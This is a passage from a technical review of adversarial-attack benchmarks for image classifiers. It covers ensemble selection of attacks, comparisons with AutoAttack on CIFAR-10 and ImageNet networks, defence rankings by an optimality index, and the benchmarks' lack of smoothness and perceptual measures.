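Here **q** lists the queries for every attack, **q**′ is the same list after attack a's share rises from $q_a$ to $\hat q$, and the bar means the average over the networks used to build the ensemble. The algorithm makes the change with the largest gain and repeats until the budget is used up or no change helps.

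The gain from adding an attack depends on which attacks are already in the ensemble. In the four-image example, suppose all three attacks take the same compute, so that A and B tie for first place. If the algorithm picks A, adding B raises the score from 0.86 to 1, and adding C changes nothing. If it picks B, adding either A or C raises the score to 1. C is the weakest attack on its own, but it finds the small perturbation that B misses.

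DDN ranks first overall among L2 attacks in *AttackBench* but does not appear in any of the L2 ensembles, probably because its best perturbations overlap too much with those from the other attacks. The smallest ensemble uses 4,000 queries per image and consists of ALMA, PDGD and APGD, with some of the PDGD and APGD runs starting from random points. The larger ensembles, with 8,000 and 12,000 queries, add runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

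#### Results against AutoAttack

The test covered 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 networks and held out the other 13. The average index on the held-out networks was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the first 17, so the choice of attacks was not specific to those 17.

The table gives the number of held-out networks, out of 13, on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

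| Norm | Index, 4,000 queries | Index, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at the standard budget, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The advantage was clearest under L2, where AutoAttack's average index was 97.1, compared with 98.8 for the small ensemble and 99.6 for the large one. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy at the standard budget fell from 20.3 percent under AutoAttack to 15.5 percent. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack remained stronger at the standard budget, by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

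The index somewhat favours the new ensembles because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles. AutoAttack also does not return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which makes it look weaker than it is wherever the true curve dips below a line. Neither problem affects robust accuracy at the standard budget, where the L2 ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries.

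Query counts are harder to compare. At the standard L2 distortion budget, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on the network, with the fewest on weak networks. An ensemble has a fixed query budget but produces the whole curve of success probability against distortion, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each distortion budget.

Cinà and colleagues advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, because only a few implementations outperform the rest. Some recent research still uses the usual attacks. *SDM* (2026), for example, compares its new attack with PGD, CW and APGD on defended networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A test at a single budget cannot show how close the attack comes to the frontier at other budgets.

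### The best defence depends on the budget

Scionis and colleagues also rank the defences without choosing a single distortion budget. For each image, they take the largest distortion that any network withstands, as measured by the 12,000-query ensemble, and call the result the defence frontier. A network's defence optimality index is the area under its robust-accuracy curve divided by the area under that of the defence frontier, so a higher score means a more robust network.

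This considerably changes the L2 ranking of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The table labels six of them with the first author's name from the paper that introduced each network.

| Network | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Place | Defence index | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | L2 | 77.1 | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| Augustin | L2 | 73.4 | 2 | 70.4 | 4 |
| Wang | L-infinity | 70.3 | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
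| Cui | L-infinity | 70.1 | 6 | 58.3 | 9 |
| Jiang | L1 | 62.2 | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 58.9 | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |

Jiang's network moves from fourteenth place to third. It misclassifies more images than Wang's within a distortion of 0.5, but its accuracy falls more slowly as the allowed distortion grows. Wang's network is therefore the better choice if only small distortions matter, but Jiang's may be better against larger ones.

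The defence index still involves choosing how to weight budgets and which norm to use. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero, including budgets at which the changes may be easy to see. The ranking also depends on the norm. A network from a paper by Gowal's team ranks first under L-infinity but only sixteenth under L2.

More queries can only lower a network's estimated robust accuracy, so if a new defence already falls below an established one with 4,000 queries, there is no need to test it with 12,000. Scionis and colleagues say that further queries cannot reverse the result. This is true only relative to the established defence's current estimate, which a stronger attack might also lower.

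### No smoothed attacks and no perceptual scores

Neither benchmark tests a smoothness constraint. *AttackBench* does not include smooth CW, smoothed PGD2, SmoothFool or the low-frequency version of CW. *Adversarial Frontiers*, the newer benchmark, tests seven attacks, all unsmoothed, and omits CW itself. The benchmarks therefore show how strong an unsmoothed baseline should be, but they give no direct evidence of how smoothing affects it.

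*AttackBench* could evaluate Smooth CW without changes, because it needs only the distortions and query counts. The query limit would even suit Smooth CW, which smooths the perturbation without querying the network. The extra computation would show only in the running time, which was more than four times CW's on photographs.

Both benchmarks also measure perturbations only by L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, with no SSIM, LPIPS or MAD scores and no tests with human viewers. An attack that accepts a slightly higher L2 distortion to make its changes harder to see would get a lower score. Scionis and colleagues mention attacks that change an image's content, or only a patch of it, as possible additions to their pool.

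The fixed budgets on leaderboards have a similar limitation. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly at the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255. A system with such a detector would stop most of these attacks, but the leaderboard counts them as successes.

Some studies outside the benchmarks combine strong attacks with perceptual measures. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped L1 attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. At selected caps, the capped perturbations had lower scores on LPIPS and DISTS, another learned measure of how different two images look. The cap does not require neighbouring pixels to change together, so the comparison does not test smoothness either.
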